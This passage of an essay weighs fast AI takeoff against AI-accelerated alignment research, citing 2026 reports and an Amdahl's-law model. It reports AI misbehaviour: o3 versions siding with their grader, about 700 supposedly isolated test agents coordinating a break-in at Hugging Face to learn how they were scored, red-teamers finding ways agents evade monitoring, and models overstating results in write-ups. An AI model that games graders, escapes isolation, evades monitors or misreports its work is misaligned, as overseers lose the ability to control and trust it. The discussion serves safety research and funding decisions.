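The technical problem Gleave had in mind was the inner optimiser, a trained system that pursues its own goal, which may differ from the one its developers trained it for. As of 2019, nobody had demonstrated one. The versions of o3 that sided with their grader are some evidence of an inner optimiser, although pleasing the grader may be a learned habit rather than a goal. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) adds that agents working inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start operating on a small scale without people knowing.

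*OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'* (Kahn, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist hoped for a slowdown even as the company described how AI was accelerating its research. Specialists still disagree about whether AI systems would by default end up with goals catastrophically different from humanity's. Shah, who now leads AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, told Robert Wiblin that there was "no particularly compelling argument" that they would.

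Gleave expected hundreds of times more people to work on safety as AI got closer. The field has grown only several-fold since then, although very short timelines are now a serious possibility. Gleave also thought deep learning was slowing down, and gave only a 10–20% chance that small variations on the techniques of the time would lead to AGI.

### What a fast takeoff removes

People can learn from an AI system's mistakes only if the system fails visibly without doing irreparable harm, they have time to respond, and the fix also works on stronger systems.

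Fast growth mainly leaves less time to fix problems. If a fix takes three months and a company builds a much stronger system every six months, each fix is ready for the next system. If a stronger system arrives every month, three will appear before the fix is ready, and it may not work on any of them.

A jump in capability can also remove the visible failure. It makes a lasting fix less likely, because nobody can test the fix on systems of intermediate capability.

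MIRI's researchers doubted that companies would produce lasting fixes even with enough time. As Bergal understood them, they expected companies to patch around problems and redeploy. She suggested looking at how technology companies had corrected faults when this might reduce their short-term profit.

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. METR investigated and found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated with one another, and that about 700 had joined the attack. The agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how OpenAI scored the evaluation. OpenAI called the break-in a "warning shot".

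The failure was visible, and people survived it. The clearest changes that followed were in monitoring. METR's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, published in October, examined the system OpenAI was using to watch its agents on 21 July. Two researchers, from METR and Redwood Research, tested it for three weeks and found several ways an agent could avoid monitoring. When they began, OpenAI was not monitoring reinforcement learning runs. In *How we detect frontier model misalignment*, also from October, OpenAI reported that it now monitored every such run, and every evaluation, for models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra.

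OpenAI closed a large gap within about three months, which is quick for a company of its size. The break-in may not have been the only cause, since outside testers were pointing out problems in the same period. Others responded more slowly. California sued OpenAI over the attack in mid-November, the Los Angeles Times reported, so the legal response had barely begun after four months.

Monitoring gives people a better chance of catching agents that look for the scoring rules, but it doesn't remove that behaviour, and the next model may be just as inclined to look for them. Models' written reasoning is also getting harder to monitor. On Shah's distinction, better monitoring falls somewhere between fixing a problem and patching over it, since it improves safety without making progress in value learning.

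Companies can also miss a warning sign they defined in advance. Anthropic had set an early-warning threshold for the risks of automated AI research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the company's models as of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. METR published the review 16 weeks later, on 5 November. If Anthropic was progressing at about twice its earlier pace, those 16 weeks were equivalent to more than seven months at the earlier pace.

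### How much AI speeds up AI research

If a fast takeoff comes, AI systems will probably have done much of the research that causes it. They could also work on value learning. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) argues that an automated AI researcher "can also be an automated safety or alignment researcher". OpenAI reported in September that it had reached its goal of an automated research intern, a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction. It aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

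If AI speeds up value learning and capabilities equally, a fast takeoff threatens premise 3 less, because both dates in the deadline model come sooner. But most of the evidence so far concerns capabilities.

METR's assessment of Anthropic is the most detailed. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that a small METR team spent 11 weeks interviewing about 15 employees and reviewing internal data on computing, staffing and model performance. The team was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. It also found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year.

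The estimate comes mainly from an index that combines many benchmarks. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores have climbed 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a METR 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. This may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because it tunes its models to benchmarks less than other companies do. Two years of progress at the old rate would take just under 13 months at 1.9 times that rate, and about 17 months at 1.4 times.

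METR's headline figure covers only well-specified tasks, and Lorica notes that much of the evidence came from tasks with clear answers. A funder can't learn much from the figure about progress on supervising work that people cannot check. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) concluded from METR's tests of public models that even capabilities are getting harder to measure.

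OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed, unaided, 46% of assigned research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Success varied widely by type of task. The agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% of the time at writing the code that runs finished models for users.

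These percentages don't translate directly into faster research. Kahn reports OpenAI's statement that its agents do three days of work for every day its human researchers do. OpenAI expects overall progress to speed up by less than the fourfold increase this seems to imply, because research has many possible bottlenecks. People still set research priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide what to deploy.

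In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026), the research group Epoch AI tested a harder part of the job by asking models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. Despite thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models, which had the advantage of already knowing about the human method, did better but still fell short.

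Agents also struggled when people judged their research as a whole. Kirgis and colleagues, in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), gave agents two research questions that human researchers had studied but not yet published on. The agents did all the engineering, but the original researchers rejected both results.

Part of the explanation is that AI does well when a program can check its work and badly when people have to judge it. But agents did badly at new training methods, which Epoch AI could score, and at the code that runs a model, which engineers can test. Tasks also vary in how much they require a new idea or an understanding of a large, complicated system. Models may get better at tasks that require more of either simply by becoming more capable. But if nobody can tell good work from bad, developers will have trouble training models to do the work well, and won't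 know when an agent has succeeded.

### Whether value learning speeds up as much

The most relevant alignment result comes from Chen and colleagues, whose agents beat experienced researchers at reducing ten well-known failures, all of which had benchmarks. So AI can already speed up the kind of value learning that companies were most likely to do anyway, possibly as much as it speeds up capabilities.

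A formula from computer engineering, usually called Amdahl's law, shows what happens to a project when AI speeds up only part of it:

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *s*) + *s*/*k*)

Here *s* is the share of the work that AI can speed up, and *k* is how many times faster that share goes. The numbers in the table are invented, including the value of 10 for *k*.

| Project | Time without AI | Share that AI speeds up | Speed-up | Time with AI |
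| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Building a dangerous system | 10 years | 80% | 3.6 times | 2.8 years |
| Fitting reward models to what users like | 8 years | 80% | 3.6 times | 2.2 years |
| Learning to judge work that people cannot check | 8 years | 40% | 1.6 times | 5.1 years |

Without help from AI, both value learning projects would have finished two years before the dangerous system. AI speeds up all three projects, but it brings the dangerous system forward so much that a way to judge work people can't check arrives more than two years too late. Better reward models still arrive in time.

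Faster AI would not solve this, because even if *k* were infinite, the dangerous system would take 2 years and the late project 4.8. Raising the share of the late project that AI can speed up would help. That share would have to reach about 72% for the project to finish within 2.8 years. Alignment researchers could raise it by finding tests for failures that currently have none, so that agents can work on them as Chen and colleagues' agents worked on their ten. This is a reason to expect research on such tests to become more valuable as AI labour gets cheaper.

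The 40% could also rise without their help, as general progress makes AI better at tasks that need judgement. OpenAI's agents doubled their success rate on short research tasks in seven months. But an agent that overstates its results, as the models in Epoch AI's test did, gives people more to check, and this project is short of capacity for checking.

### Leaving the work to AI

Some people conclude that AI will soon make today's alignment research obsolete. *Claims about counterfactual value of interventions given AI assistance should be consistent* traces this reasoning to a debate about s-risks, the risks of suffering on an enormous scale. Critics of s-risk research often say that people can leave it to aligned AI systems. The essay replies that the same argument applies to alignment, because OpenAI and Anthropic also planned to hand much of their alignment work to AI. It says many alignment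 researchers find two claims plausible:

1. Aligning models on tasks that people can evaluate is not very hard, and companies would do it anyway to get useful products.
2. Models that only make predictions, and don't act on their own, could help align systems on harder tasks with very little risk of a takeover.

If both are true, AI will do a lot of the alignment work that people now do. A commenter on the essay already gave alignment work less value for this reason.

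The claim about useful products restates premise 1 for narrow value learning, where the evidence is strong. The claim about safe assistants has held up less well. Companies are using agents that write code and run experiments, and the Hugging Face attack showed what agents can do to find out how a test is scored. An unreliable assistant is most dangerous in alignment research that people can't check, because a flawed answer may look like a good one.

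The essay also gives reasons for people to do some of the alignment research themselves. They need practice to recognise good work, and what they produce can serve as training data for the AI systems that take over the research. They also learn how hard the problem is, which helps them decide whether to avoid building certain systems at all. And if each generation of AI helps to align the next, early mistakes could carry through to every later generation.

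A more hopeful argument applies to value learning in particular. If a system's goal is to find out what people want and do it, understanding people better helps it achieve that goal, so it has a reason to finish the research itself. A fast takeoff would put more intelligence to work on the problem, and developers would only need to get the first such system roughly right. But this only works if the system already has that goal. MIRI's researchers always said that the hard part was making a system care about what people want, and a system that merely pleases its grader would have no reason to correct the grader's mistakes.

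In 2025, the alignment writer Vladimir Nesov drew nearly the opposite conclusion from the prospect of automated research. He argued that long research projects are still worth pursuing under short timelines, because AI systems might finish what people won't have time to. When capable AI researchers arrive, people will have to tell them what to work on, and can only point them to ideas that someone has already developed to some degree. Even research that is far from complete gives people something to hand over. Without it, they would depend more on the AI's own judgement about what matters. Nesov thought this applied most to theoretical subjects such as agent foundations, which are unlikely to produce practical methods soon.

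His argument can hold even if long timelines are unlikely, but it needs a period when AI can do useful research under human direction. A sudden jump in AI capabilities might leave no such period. The argument is strongest if AI becomes a good researcher well before it becomes dangerous.

A critic replied that short timelines probably still make such research about a tenth as useful. Half-finished work may be better than none, but the hours spent on it could have gone into testing current models or improving policy. If the ideas are wrong, passing them on could also mislead AI researchers. And people who have spent years on a theory have a motive to believe that someone will finish it.

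The warning about motives is fair, but it applies equally to researchers who want to think their practical work is urgent. The factor of ten was one person's guess. If it is right, a long project is still the better choice when it would otherwise be more than ten times as valuable as the alternative. That may be true of a few projects, but it is not true of most.

How useful unfinished work on value learning is to an AI system doing the research depends a lot on how precisely the problem is stated. A vague proposal for learning what humanity would want on reflection gives the system little to go on and gives people no way to judge its answer. A precise statement of what would count as eliciting a model's latent knowledge, with examples of proposals that fail and why, is much more useful even if nobody has a solution. Such work also answers part of the critic's objection, because the same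 examples can help people test current models.

AI labour is already available to anyone who can pay for it. The median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, or about $600,000 over 250 working days. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports bills of up to $23,000 a day. A funder could buy the same help for a small alignment group, but the group would need problems it could state clearly and people who could tell whether the answers were right. If OpenAI meets its target for an automated AI researcher, funders and alignment groups have about 15 months to prepare.
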